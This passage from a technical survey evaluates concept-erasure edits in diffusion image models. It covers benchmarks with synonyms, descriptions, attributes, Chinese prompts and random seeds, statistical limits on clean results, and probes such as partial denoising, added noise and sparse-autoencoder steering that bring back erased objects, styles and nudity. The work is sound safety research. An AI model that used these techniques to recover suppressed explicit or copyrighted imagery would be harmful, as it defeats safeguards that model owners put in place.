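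Other evidence suggests that a model may not need combination units. In *Cones*, switching off the separate neuron groups for several subjects made the model draw those subjects together in one image. Zhang and colleagues inspected attention maps from FLUX.1 and found clear responses to each part but no distinct response to the objectionable combination. The attention maps are weak evidence, because each map shows the response to a particular word and these combinations have no word of their own.

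The measurements by Xiao and colleagues are more informative. They compared the model's activity for an object with a running average. Before the edit, their estimates correspond to an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 for forbidden styles and 0.71 for permitted styles, where 1 means the same direction. After training, the similarity was about 0.87 for permitted styles and zero or below for forbidden styles. The edit therefore created a separation that this measure barely detected in the original model. Evidently, an edit can make a model treat a combination differently even if no one has first found a unit that represents it.

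No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model after a combination edit to see whether the combination returns. Nie and colleagues tested CoGFD without further training, and Xiao and colleagues state that their evaluation doesn't establish whether someone could recover the erased concepts. Mansi and colleagues did train an edited model further, but the edit had removed a single concept. Combinations could be especially vulnerable to resurgence, because the edit deliberately preserves the model's ability to draw the parts, and later training might only have to reconnect them. A simple experiment would be to suppress sketches of cats, fine-tune the model on sketches of houses, and measure how often it produces sketches of cats.

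## Tests with new wordings, scenes and random seeds

An edit is made using a limited set of prompts, but users can write anything. Nie and colleagues tested this on combinations of concepts by editing one combination and generating images for 99 others. In tests on single concepts, the result depended heavily on how the new prompts differed from those used for the edit.

### How to build a prompt test

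Suppose an edit has suppressed "cat" using short prompts such as "a small cat on a chair". A tester can change the prompt in several ways.

| Change | Example | What it would mean if cats still appear |
|---|---|---|
| New sentence | "Near the window sits a cat" | The edit depends on the sentence pattern |
| Added attributes | "a large red cat" | Other words weaken the edit |
| Synonym | "a kitten" | The edit covers one word and not its equivalents |
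| Description | "a whiskered pet that purrs" | The model can draw cats without the name |
| Narrower term | "a Siamese" | The edit misses particular kinds of cat |
| Another language | The same request in Chinese | The edit covers only the language of the training prompts |
| Several concepts | "a cat beside a teapot" | The edit fails in busier scenes |

The tester should also run the unedited model on every prompt. If that model rarely draws a cat for "a whiskered pet that purrs", a low detection rate after the edit is weak evidence that the edit worked. A complete test includes prompts for concepts the model should keep, some unrelated to the removed concept (a bicycle) and some similar to it (a dog).

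Few benchmarks test new wordings, scenes and random seeds together. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) translates the names of its 33 concepts into other languages and also checks closely related concepts. No method came first on all six of its criteria.

### Synonyms and descriptions

*EMMA* covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and 7 categories of inappropriate content. It tested four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a fifth, Forget-Me-Not, on version 2.1, with 30 images per prompt. For most concepts, ChatGPT wrote ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones, none containing the concept's name. ChatGPT also picked the five most similar concepts in the same category, to test retention. Human raters checked that the indirect prompts made sense.

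The published scores count images without the target. The table converts them to detection rates for objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Target, by name | Target, by synonym | Target, by short description | Target, by long description | Random retained objects | Similar retained objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
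| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| *Ablating Concepts* | 83.5% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 94.4% | 94.2% |

MACE nearly eliminates objects that the prompt names, but they still appear in 29.5% of images when the prompt describes them at length. The unedited model also draws the object less often from a description than from its name, so the raw rates understate the difference. As a share of the unedited model's rate for the same type of prompt, MACE's rate is 1.5% with names and 38% with long descriptions, while UCE's is 18% and 34%.

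The choice of prompts therefore changes which method looks best. MACE does much better than UCE on prompts that name the concept, but UCE does slightly better on prompts that describe it and also does less damage to similar objects.

The researchers conclude that existing methods remove concepts only superficially, and the figures partly support this. MACE and UCE change how the model responds to particular text vectors, so a description that produces different vectors can avoid much of the edit. Yet both methods cut detections from long descriptions by more than 60%, so their effect extends well beyond the concept's name.

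Comparison with the unedited model matters even more for celebrities and art styles. MACE scores 97.6% for suppressing celebrities described at length, but the unedited model already scores 92.5% because it rarely draws the right person from a description. For art styles described at length, MACE scores 93.1% and the unedited model 89.1%. The detection rate therefore falls only from 10.9% to 6.9%, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the original rate. Some of the remaining detections may be classifier errors, which an edit cannot remove.

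The result for *Ablating Concepts* is suspicious. The edit barely worked, leaving the named object in 83.5% of images, and other researchers have had much more success with the same method.

### Subclasses, added attributes and colours that move

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used the same 79 objects but varied the scene instead of the name. Each prompt can include one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave any of these out. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. The researchers generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model. They tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated experiments on versions 1.5 and 2.1. CLIP and three vision-language models checked the images.

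After models were edited to suppress an object, CLIP still detected it in 23% to 34% of images generated from prompts for the object and its variants, compared with 93% before the edit. The object appeared more often the further the prompt was from the object's name alone. In one example, none of the edited models shown produced a bird for "a bird", but all of them did for "a red bird". Some of the prompts are odd, such as those for metallic pizzas, but the unedited model could draw them.

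Recognition of retained concepts fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. This is much worse than in *EMMA*, perhaps because most of these prompts also request a size, colour or material. Damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. In one example, models could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was removed.

The edits rarely extended from a broad category to its members. After they removed "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. The edits worked better on kitchenware and indoor objects, where the rate was 57% to 66%.

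Saha and colleagues treat these results as evasion, which is fair if the owner wants to prevent pictures of all vehicles. But someone who removes "vehicle" might only expect the general word to stop working, and the methods received no list of vehicles. Owners should therefore name the members of a category as well as the category itself.

For objects such as "couch", the researchers removed 63 variants ("red couch", "large couch" and so on), either one after another or all at once. Removing them one after another suppressed the plain object much better. That comparison measures only suppression, though, and dozens of successive edits could also do more damage to concepts the model should keep.

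Another experiment tested whether suppressing an object shifts its attribute to a different object. The prompts paired an object and an attribute with a second object, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". The unedited model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of images. After the first object was suppressed, this rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM, which trains a small add-on). For example, the couch disappeared and the plants turned blue. Dai and colleagues described the same effect with a blue dog, and it appears from these figures to be common.

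### New sentences and Chinese prompts on Z-Image

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also tested the newer transformer Z-Image. Its method trains the model on the partly denoised latents it reaches during its own generation. At each latent, the model learns to produce the output for "a cat in a garden" that the original model would produce for "a dog in a garden". Earlier methods mostly train on latents from the original model, which the edited model may never reach.

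Each edit was trained on 1,000 short English prompts with a cat as the subject. One test used 100 new prompts with the same templates. The other used different sentence structures, such as "I spotted a cat near a window", with 100 English prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 100 in English and 100 in Chinese for Z-Image. A vision-language model checked the generated images for cats.

| Model | Method | Cats, familiar templates | Cats, new wordings |
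|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No edit | 96% | 99% |
| | UCE | 54% | 38% |
| | SPM | 39% | 38% |
| | *Ablating Concepts* | 8% | 1% |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0% | 1% |
| Z-Image | No edit | 100% | 100% |
| | ESD-style | 14% | 52% |
| | DVE (no training) | 20% | 16% |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new sentences were no harder than the old ones, probably because they still contain the word "cat". The results changed much more for the ESD-style edit on Z-Image, where the failure rate rose from 14% to 52%. The Chinese prompts could account for the whole increase. If the edit still failed on 14% of the new English prompts, a failure rate of 90% on the Chinese ones would give an average of 52%. Zheng and colleagues report only the combined rate, so their results don't show how much of the increase came from the new sentences and how much from the change of language.

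They also wrote the ESD-style version themselves, because the original was designed for Stable Diffusion, and a different adaptation might perform better. OPSD-Erase's own result is still impressive, because its training prompts contained no Chinese.

The two laboratories got conflicting results for older methods. UCE suppresses objects far better than *Ablating Concepts* in *EMMA*, but *Ablating Concepts* does far better in the cat test. The cat test covers only one concept, with an explicit replacement, and its training prompts may also have suited *Ablating Concepts* better. A ranking from one benchmark may therefore not hold in another.

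In another test on Z-Image, Zheng and colleagues removed ten concepts together, replacing each with another, such as bananas with apples and umbrellas with swords. After the ESD-style edit, the targets still appeared in 3% (snowmen) to 50% (umbrellas) of images, while OPSD-Erase reduced this to 0% for all ten. OPSD-Erase also reached 0% for all ten when it removed the concepts one at a time over ten successive edits, so later edits had not visibly undone earlier ones.

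For most of the methods compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4, inputs found by deliberate search recovered a suppressed concept more often than ordinary prompts did.

### What a clean result can rule out

A detection rate of 0% in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the edited model draws the concept in a fraction $p$ of images, and the tester generates $n$ independent images. The chance that none of them contains the concept is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

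$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 50 images, the limit is 5.8%. A model that draws a cat in about one image out of seventeen would still produce no cats in a 50-image test about one time in twenty.

| Independent images, no detections | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

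If each zero for OPSD-Erase comes from 100 independent images, the true rate for any one concept could still be as high as 3%. That limit applies only to prompts like those tested. Even if "a photo of a cat" produced a thousand images without a cat, the result would not limit the rate for descriptions of a cat or for prompts in Chinese.

The formula assumes that images are independent, but images from the same prompt are not. Whether the edit succeeds or fails on a prompt with one seed, it is likely to do the same with other seeds. Ten more images from the same prompt therefore add less information than ten images from new prompts.

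Images that share a seed are not fully independent tests, because the starting noise fixes much of the composition. A seed whose layout leaves no room for a cat can produce images without one for several prompts. If a tester uses the same ten seeds for each of five prompts, the 50 images sample only five wordings and ten starting points. Using a new prompt and a new seed for every image gives the most information about the overall rate. Reusing seeds helps when comparing the edited model with the original, because any difference between two images made with the same prompt and seed comes from the edit.

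### When one seed passes and another fails

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed matters. They ran edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 prompts for explicit content, first with one fixed seed per prompt and then with 20 random seeds each, for 4,000 images per method. They also measured how often prompts that passed with the fixed seed failed with other seeds.

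| Method | Detected, one seed per prompt | Detected, 20 seeds per prompt | Detected with new seeds, among prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The overall detection rate hardly changes between one seed and twenty, so testing many prompts with one seed each gives a good estimate of that rate. But it cannot show that a particular prompt is safe. With UCE, prompts that had passed still produced the concept in a quarter of new images. Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting".

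The ESD figures also give a rough estimate of how strongly failures cluster by prompt. With the fixed seed, 28 prompts failed and 172 passed. The prompts that passed gave detections in 7% of their 3,440 new images, or about 241. If the total of 510 detections refers to the same images, the other 269 came from the 28 prompts that had failed, a rate of 48% across their 560 images. An image is thus much more likely to fail if another image from the same prompt has failed, and the difference between the two rates, about 0.4, is the correlation $\rho$ between two images from the same prompt.

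Survey statisticians use this correlation to work out how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth. With $m$ images per prompt and $n$ images in total,

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For $n=4{,}000$, $m=20$ and $\rho=0.4$, the images are equivalent to about 465 independent ones. With the same correlation, 50 images made from five prompts with ten seeds each would be equivalent to about 11. If all 50 were clean, the upper limit would be 24%, compared with 5.8% for 50 independent images. The correlation will differ for other concepts and edits, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

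Seeds matter for ordinary objects too. In a test of ten ImageNet classes with 500 seeds each, UCE left the target in 2.6% of images on average but left garbage trucks in 14.8%. A tester would have an 85% chance of seeing no truck with one seed, and still about a 20% chance with ten independent seeds.

The choice of detector can add more uncertainty than sampling does. With an effective sample size of 465 images, sampling error is about three percentage points either way. For the same ESD edit, one detector flagged 5.3% of the 4,000 images and another flagged 12.8%. Human raters, who saw 2,000 images from 100 prompts, found explicit content in 24% of them.

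#### Training on the seeds that fail

Koma and colleagues think seed dependence comes from how retraining methods choose their examples. These methods draw starting noise at random, but as training suppresses the concept, fewer starts produce it. Most updates then train the model on images that already lack the concept.

Their remedy generates 20 candidate images at each training step, and a classifier gives each one a confidence $a_i$ that it contains the concept. Each candidate then receives the weight

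$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\bar a+\gamma}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average confidence and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the average is 0.1, a candidate with a confidence of 0.9 counts about nine times as much as an average one. The method trains only on the four candidates with the highest weights.

For ESD, this reduced detections over 20 seeds from 12.8% to 5.0%. Among prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, detections fell from 7% to 2%. Three other retraining methods also improved. A different classifier from the one used in training scored the results. The extra candidates lengthened training by one to three hours.

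Suppression was much weaker on newer models. An existing edit of FLUX.1 only reduced detections from 39% to 25%, and the new sampling lowered them to 18%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the corresponding reduction was from 31% to 23%. Choosing seeds more carefully helps but doesn't make up for a weak edit.

### Comparing suppression and damage together

A model that draws nothing recognisable would pass every test of suppression. Zheng and colleagues found something close to this when they removed several kinds of inappropriate content from Z-Image. A detector flagged fewer images from the ESD-style edit (1.3%) than from OPSD-Erase (4.1%). But the ESD-style edit also lowered the model's score on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the objects a prompt requests, from 61.2 to 14.5. The model edited with OPSD-Erase scored 55.2.

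Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron removed the target from every image, but the average CLIP score for general image generation fell from 25.75 to 14.07. Their own method removed the target from 96.8% of images and scored 24.57. On Stable Diffusion 3, ConceptPrune suppressed the target in 97.8% of images and their method in 96.8%, but ConceptPrune's CLIP score was almost ten points lower.

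Readers can compare methods in the results from Saha and colleagues by looking for cases where one beats another on both counts.

| Method | Target recognised (lower is better) | Retained concepts recognised (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
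| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

RECE, which repeats UCE's closed-form edit several times, beats AdvUnlearn, MACE, ESD and SPM at both removing the target and preserving retained concepts. UCE leaves the target in seven more images per hundred than RECE but preserves retained concepts in nine more, so the choice between them depends on whether removal or preservation matters more.

The best choice also varies with the kind of concept. Among the edits that effectively remove named objects in *EMMA*, UCE protects similar concepts best. For art styles, MACE and UCE suppress named styles about equally well (3.6% and 4.7% detected), but MACE preserves similar styles far better (58.1% against 30.2% for UCE, compared with 68.7% for the unedited model). Forget-Me-Not leaves the named object in 94% of images, as often as the unedited model does, yet reduces recognition of randomly chosen objects that should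 be retained from 93% to 75%.

Many methods have a strength setting like ESD's $\eta$, so a single pair of figures measured at one setting may reflect only how the researchers tuned each method. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, vary the strength and compare the resulting curves. They measure damage separately on 5,000 ordinary captions and on 50 other celebrities or styles that the methods did not see during training. They report that existing methods can preserve ordinary scenes but still preserve close peers poorly, such as Will Smith after Barack Obama is removed.

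Their own method changes the key and value vectors for the target's name until they differ from the originals by a chosen amount. It also favors new vectors that keep at least 40% of their original similarity to a general replacement, such as "person". No competing method beat it on both suppression and preservation for celebrities, styles, or characters and products, but the tests covered only four targets in each category.

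Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, propose a single score instead. If $A$ is the percentage of attempts that still produce the target, the score is

$$\text{BEUS}=\frac{2sq}{s+q},\qquad s=1-\frac{A}{100},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})}$$

This is the harmonic mean of suppression $s$ and image quality $q$, so a low value of either lowers the score. But the logarithm understates severe damage. With natural logarithms, the UCE model that broke down after 500 artists were removed (FID 72.4) would score 0.32 with perfect suppression, the same as an undamaged model (FID 14.5) that still drew the target in 61% of attempts.

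## Tests inside the edited model

If an edited model's images contain no cats, the model may have lost the ability to draw one, or it may have kept that ability while the word "cat" no longer triggers it. The two cases look the same to someone who only types prompts, but they differ once someone supplies a half-finished picture or trains the weights further. To tell them apart, researchers leave the edited weights alone, change the latent or the internal activity during generation, and check whether a cat appears.

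### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that developed MACE) proposes two ways an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the process that steers the image towards the prompt. Prompting with the concept's name then produces something else, but the model may still be able to generate the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to generate the concept under any prompt.

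Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer:

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The left side is the probability that the model draws picture $x$ when the prompt is $c$. On the right, $p(x)$ is the probability of that picture without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the second factor. Avoidance lowers $p(c\mid x)$ for pictures of the concept, and removal lowers $p(x)$. Dividing either factor by 100 has the same effect on the product, so a test that uses only prompts can't show which factor changed. If something other than the prompt steers the image towards churches, they should return after avoidance but stay rare after removal.

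The training objectives give a first hint of whether a method removes a concept or teaches the model to avoid it. ESD and UCE target the model's response to the concept's name, which looks like avoidance. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the network worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The Task Vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Removal is more plausible for the last two methods because they learn from pictures of the concept.

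### Four kinds of probe

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles, and generated more than 100,000 images. Two of the methods were versions of ESD. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains the other layers. Another method, STEREO, fine-tunes the model against prompts that defeat the edit.

The first kind of probe provides visual context. In one version, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model completes the picture. In the other, the edited model fills in a blank square in a finished picture. The second kind adds extra random noise during generation, which lets the image deviate further from its usual path. The third uses a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, to steer the image towards the concept. The fourth tracks what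 the model generates for the concept's name as the edit gets stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the suppressed concept. The last column gives its accuracy on concepts the model should still draw.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise, best of 24 images | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
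| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods leave the concept in less than 5% of images. Their results differ widely when the original model runs the first ten steps and the edited model completes the picture. The UCE model then produces the concept in 62% of cases, compared with 3% for the gradient-ascent model.

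The blank-square test is much less informative. The classifier detected the concept in 62% to 69% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. But it scored the whole picture, and the square covered only about a fifth of that, so most of the evidence for the concept came from the source image. CLIP scores for the square alone ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. The Task Vector model scored 25.9 and filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it did well on most of the other probes.

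The noise results partly reflect how the researchers chose the images. For each prompt, they generated 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. If a model draws the concept in 1% of images, there is a 21% chance that at least one of 24 independent images contains it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* reran this probe on 67 combinations of concept and method. The average success rate was 4% for a single image at the default setting and 39% for the best of 24. Choosing the best image therefore probably explains much of the increase, though stronger noise may also contribute.

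The amount of noise also matters in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues used a standard sampler that adds random noise at every step and found the erased concept in 17% of images from models edited with UCE and 20% from models edited with ESD-x. A detection rate measured with one sampler may therefore not hold for another.

For the classifier probe, the Paper Notes website's summary of the published paper gives rates of 46% for UCE, 48% for ESD-x, 30% for Task Vector, 6% for STEREO and 4% for gradient ascent.

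The last probe examines what the edited model draws in place of the erased concept. If an edit has removed the concept but left guidance intact, the prompt should produce the nearest thing the model can still draw. As predicted, models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, and their images moved steadily away from the original as the edit grew stronger. ESD's images moved early, changed less after that, and varied more from one to the next. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, so this is only supporting evidence.

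#### Which methods avoid and which remove

UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u seem to work by avoidance in most of the tests, and gradient ascent seems to work by removal. The other methods give mixed results. STEREO resists added noise, but its models complete the concept in 21% of cases after ten steps. RECE resists noise better than ESD but completes pictures about as often. Task Vector resists completion but fills in missing parts of a painting. An automated search for inputs divided the methods similarly. It recovered the concept in 71% of images for UCE, 6% for Task Vector and STEREO, and 0.6% for gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

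The more resistant models are also worse at drawing unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognised these concepts in only about 52% of images, compared with 75% for UCE. General damage doesn't fully explain the resistance, because the gradient-ascent model still draws about half of the unrelated concepts but completes only 1% to 3% of the suppressed ones. A more likely reason is that lowering the probability of one kind of picture also lowers it for others that share its features.

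The two categories are best treated as ends of a scale. The probes do not measure $p(x)$ directly, and the study covers only one old model. A method's place on the scale may also depend on how long the researchers ran it. To limit the damage, they ran gradient ascent for only 10 training steps on two concepts and 60 on the rest.

### Adding the original model's features

Having the model complete a picture shows whether the whole network can still produce a concept, but not which internal signals the edit weakened. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, from November 2026, introduces SAE-Audit, a test that looks for those signals and restores them.

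The test compares pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat or a dog on a busy pavement. The researchers ran both prompts through the original and the edited model and read the activity with sparse autoencoders trained only on the original. For feature $i$, let $\mu_i^{N}$ be the average difference in strength between the cat and dog prompts in the original model, and $\mu_i^{E}$ the same difference in the edited model. They compute

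$$A_i=\frac{|\mu_i^{N}|}{\text{standard deviation of the difference}},\qquad R_i=\frac{\mu_i^{E}}{\mu_i^{N}}\ \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

$A_i$ is high if the feature reliably distinguishes cats from dogs in the original model. $R_i$ is the share of that difference that survives the edit. The test selects features with a high value of $A_i(1-R_i)$, meaning they used to respond to cats and now respond much less. For example, a feature with $A_i=4$ scores 3.6 if a tenth of the difference remains and 0.4 if nine-tenths remain.

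The researchers selected ten features in each of three blocks and combined them into a direction $d$ for each block, using the strengths from the original model. During generation, they changed the edited model's activity $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same direction goes into every position and every denoising step, whatever the prompt or seed. If cats return in new scenes, the edited model can evidently still turn this signal into a cat.

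#### Results for 67 pairs

The experiment combined 13 concepts with six editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gives 78 pairs. Five of the methods change cross-attention weights in this experiment: ESD-x, UCE, MACE, and two not discussed earlier, SPEED and SDErasure. The sixth, ESD-u, changes other layers.

Before testing for recovery, the researchers checked that each edit had worked. In 21% of the 15,600 combinations of prompt and seed, the original model generated the concept properly and the edited model still generated it. The researchers dropped 11 pairs, seven of them involving SPEED, because too few usable cases remained, and ran the main test on the other 67.

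A pair counted as recovered if a detector found the concept significantly more often with the chosen direction than with a random one, by at least 20 percentage points. The researchers ran every test twice, choosing the three blocks by a different rule each time. One rule favoured blocks that responded most consistently to the concept, and the other favoured blocks whose response was largest relative to background activity.

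| Kind of concept | Pairs tested | Recovered, most consistent blocks | Recovered, largest response | Recovered with either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Art styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Twenty-six of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity recovered under at least one of the two rules, compared with 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The total of 40 is generous because each pair had two chances to count as recovered. Nineteen recovered under both rules.

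Recovery seems to depend on which layers are edited. Edits confined to cross-attention allowed recovery in 35 of 54 pairs, while ESD-u, the only method here that edits other layers, allowed it in 5 of 13. This fits the idea that cross-attention edits mostly block the prompt's access to the concept. ESD-u also completed fewer pictures than ESD-x in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. But because only one method edits other layers, something else about ESD-u could be responsible.

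#### What the controls rule out

Random changes to a network's activity might also bring a concept back by disrupting the edit, so the researchers compared the chosen direction with several others of the same size. The figures are detection rates averaged over the 67 pairs, using the blocks with the largest response.

| What the researchers added | Concept detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Features that the edit weakened | 40% |
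| Features chosen with SAeUron's score | 35% |
| Features with the largest response to the concept | 22% |
| The average difference in activity, without an autoencoder | 20% |
| Features for a different concept | 4% |
| Random features | 2% |

The low rates for random features and for a different concept show that recovery requires a direction specific to the target. Another control, run with the other choice of blocks, used features whose response had survived the edit. They restored the concept in 4% of images, compared with 22% for the weakened features. This makes sense because the edited model already has those signals and still doesn't generate the concept.

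The link to the edit is less clear because SAeUron's score, which doesn't depend on what the edit weakened, did nearly as well on average. In a separate test on cats removed with UCE, using the same blocks and strength for both, SAeUron's features recovered cats in 21 of 48 images and the weakened features in 8. Researchers can therefore find an effective direction without knowing what the edit changed.

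A concept can remain in the model even when a test fails to recover it. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the weakened features recovered none of the 14 pairs, but a simpler method, adding the average difference in activity, recovered nine. The pictures from the simpler method had the right brushwork but often lost the composition.

#### How much of the concept comes back

A detector can respond to part of a concept. Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 also met a CLIP-based standard for keeping the scene. For bicycles, the added direction often filled the image with repeated frames. In one set of tests, the prompts also asked for a person, but a detector found one in only 1% of the resulting images. Failures for cats included patches of fur and a single eye at the edge of the picture.

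A detector can also mistake one feature of an artist's style for the whole style. The detector for Seurat, who painted in small dots, chose among 40 named artists and five general labels, and it assigned 94% of the images recovered from ESD-x to Seurat. When the researchers added the label "a pointillist painting", that share fell to 19%. For the original model's images, it fell only from 88% to 75%. The added direction had restored the dots more than Seurat's style as a whole.

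Human raters judged one sample of images, from a model edited with UCE to remove cats. At least two of three raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images made with the chosen direction added, 2 of 20 with a random direction added and 1 of 20 with nothing added. In 10 of the 20 images made with the chosen direction, they also agreed that the rest of the scene matched the prompt. This is good evidence that recognisable cats can return, but it covers only one concept and one removal method.

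#### Weaker results in new tests

The researchers call the main experiment exploratory because they made some choices after seeing test results. They then ran two smaller tests, fixing the direction and its strength before generating any test images.

| Condition | Cats removed with UCE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | English springers removed, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
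| Edited model | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Random direction added | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Chosen direction added | 7 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

The first test gave 7 cats against none, a difference of 15 percentage points. This is less than the 20 points the main experiment required, and the rate is far below the 76% reported there for the same concept and method. The test was harder because it kept every prompt and seed, including those for which the original model produced no detectable cat. Even so, the direction restored only a third as many cats as the 21 the original model produced.

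On FLUX, the chosen direction produced three more dogs than the random one. It also raised the detector's average confidence by 0.03 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated range for this difference excludes zero. There may be a small effect, but this is weak evidence that the results extend to transformer models, and the edit was also incomplete.

### When the probe supplies the concept

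SAE-Audit adds a direction taken from the original model, which could draw the concept. If adding a "cat" signal makes the edited model produce a cat, the information may have been in the edited model all along, or the signal may have supplied it. SAE-Audit acknowledges this limitation, stating that its test measures how the edited model responds to the supplied direction and does not establish how much of the concept the model retained.

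Their own results show that the objection is serious. When they added a direction for cats to an ESD-x model prompted for dogs, cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without the addition, and the number of images with a dog fell from 32 to 20. With prompts for trucks, cats appeared in 5 of 40. Adding the direction can therefore produce a cat even when the prompt is for something else. Zeroing the selected features in the edited model without adding anything recovered no cats, so the effect depends on the added values.

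A direction is a single list of numbers applied identically at every position, so it can't specify where the ears belong or how fur looks from the side. The edited model's later layers must supply those details. If the edit changed only cross-attention, the feed-forward and self-attention layers are identical to those of the original model and probably still respond to the signals they used before. It is uncertain whether they hold anything specific to cats. A network that can draw dogs and foxes might assemble a passable cat from the same parts if the direction pushes it strongly enough towards whiskers and pointed ears.

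None of SAE-Audit's controls addresses this possibility. The random features used as one control carry no information about cats, while the truck features used as another carry information about trucks. Both controls show that recovery requires the right information, but this would be true whether the edited model had kept the concept or received it from the probe.

The same objection applies to several of Lu and colleagues' probes. A picture that the original model has worked on for ten steps may already contain the outline of a church, and a classifier trained to recognise churches supplies information about them at every step. Models edited by gradient ascent provide a partial control. Given the same kind of half-finished pictures, they completed the concept in only 3% of cases, so the unfinished picture isn't enough by itself. But gradient ascent trains the network to handle pictures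 of the concept badly, so it may spoil a church that a network with no knowledge of churches would finish reasonably well.

Adding noise is less open to this objection because random noise contains no information about the concept. CLIP does use such information to choose among the 24 images, but it can only choose a church that the edited model has already generated. The noise results are better evidence that the edited model retains something of the concept, even though they exaggerate how often it appears. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) found that suitable starting noise can also yield suppressed concepts, and *M-ErasureBench* (2026) reports the same for most of its object categories. However, methods that derive the noise from a picture of the concept again supply information about it.

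#### A model that never learned the concept

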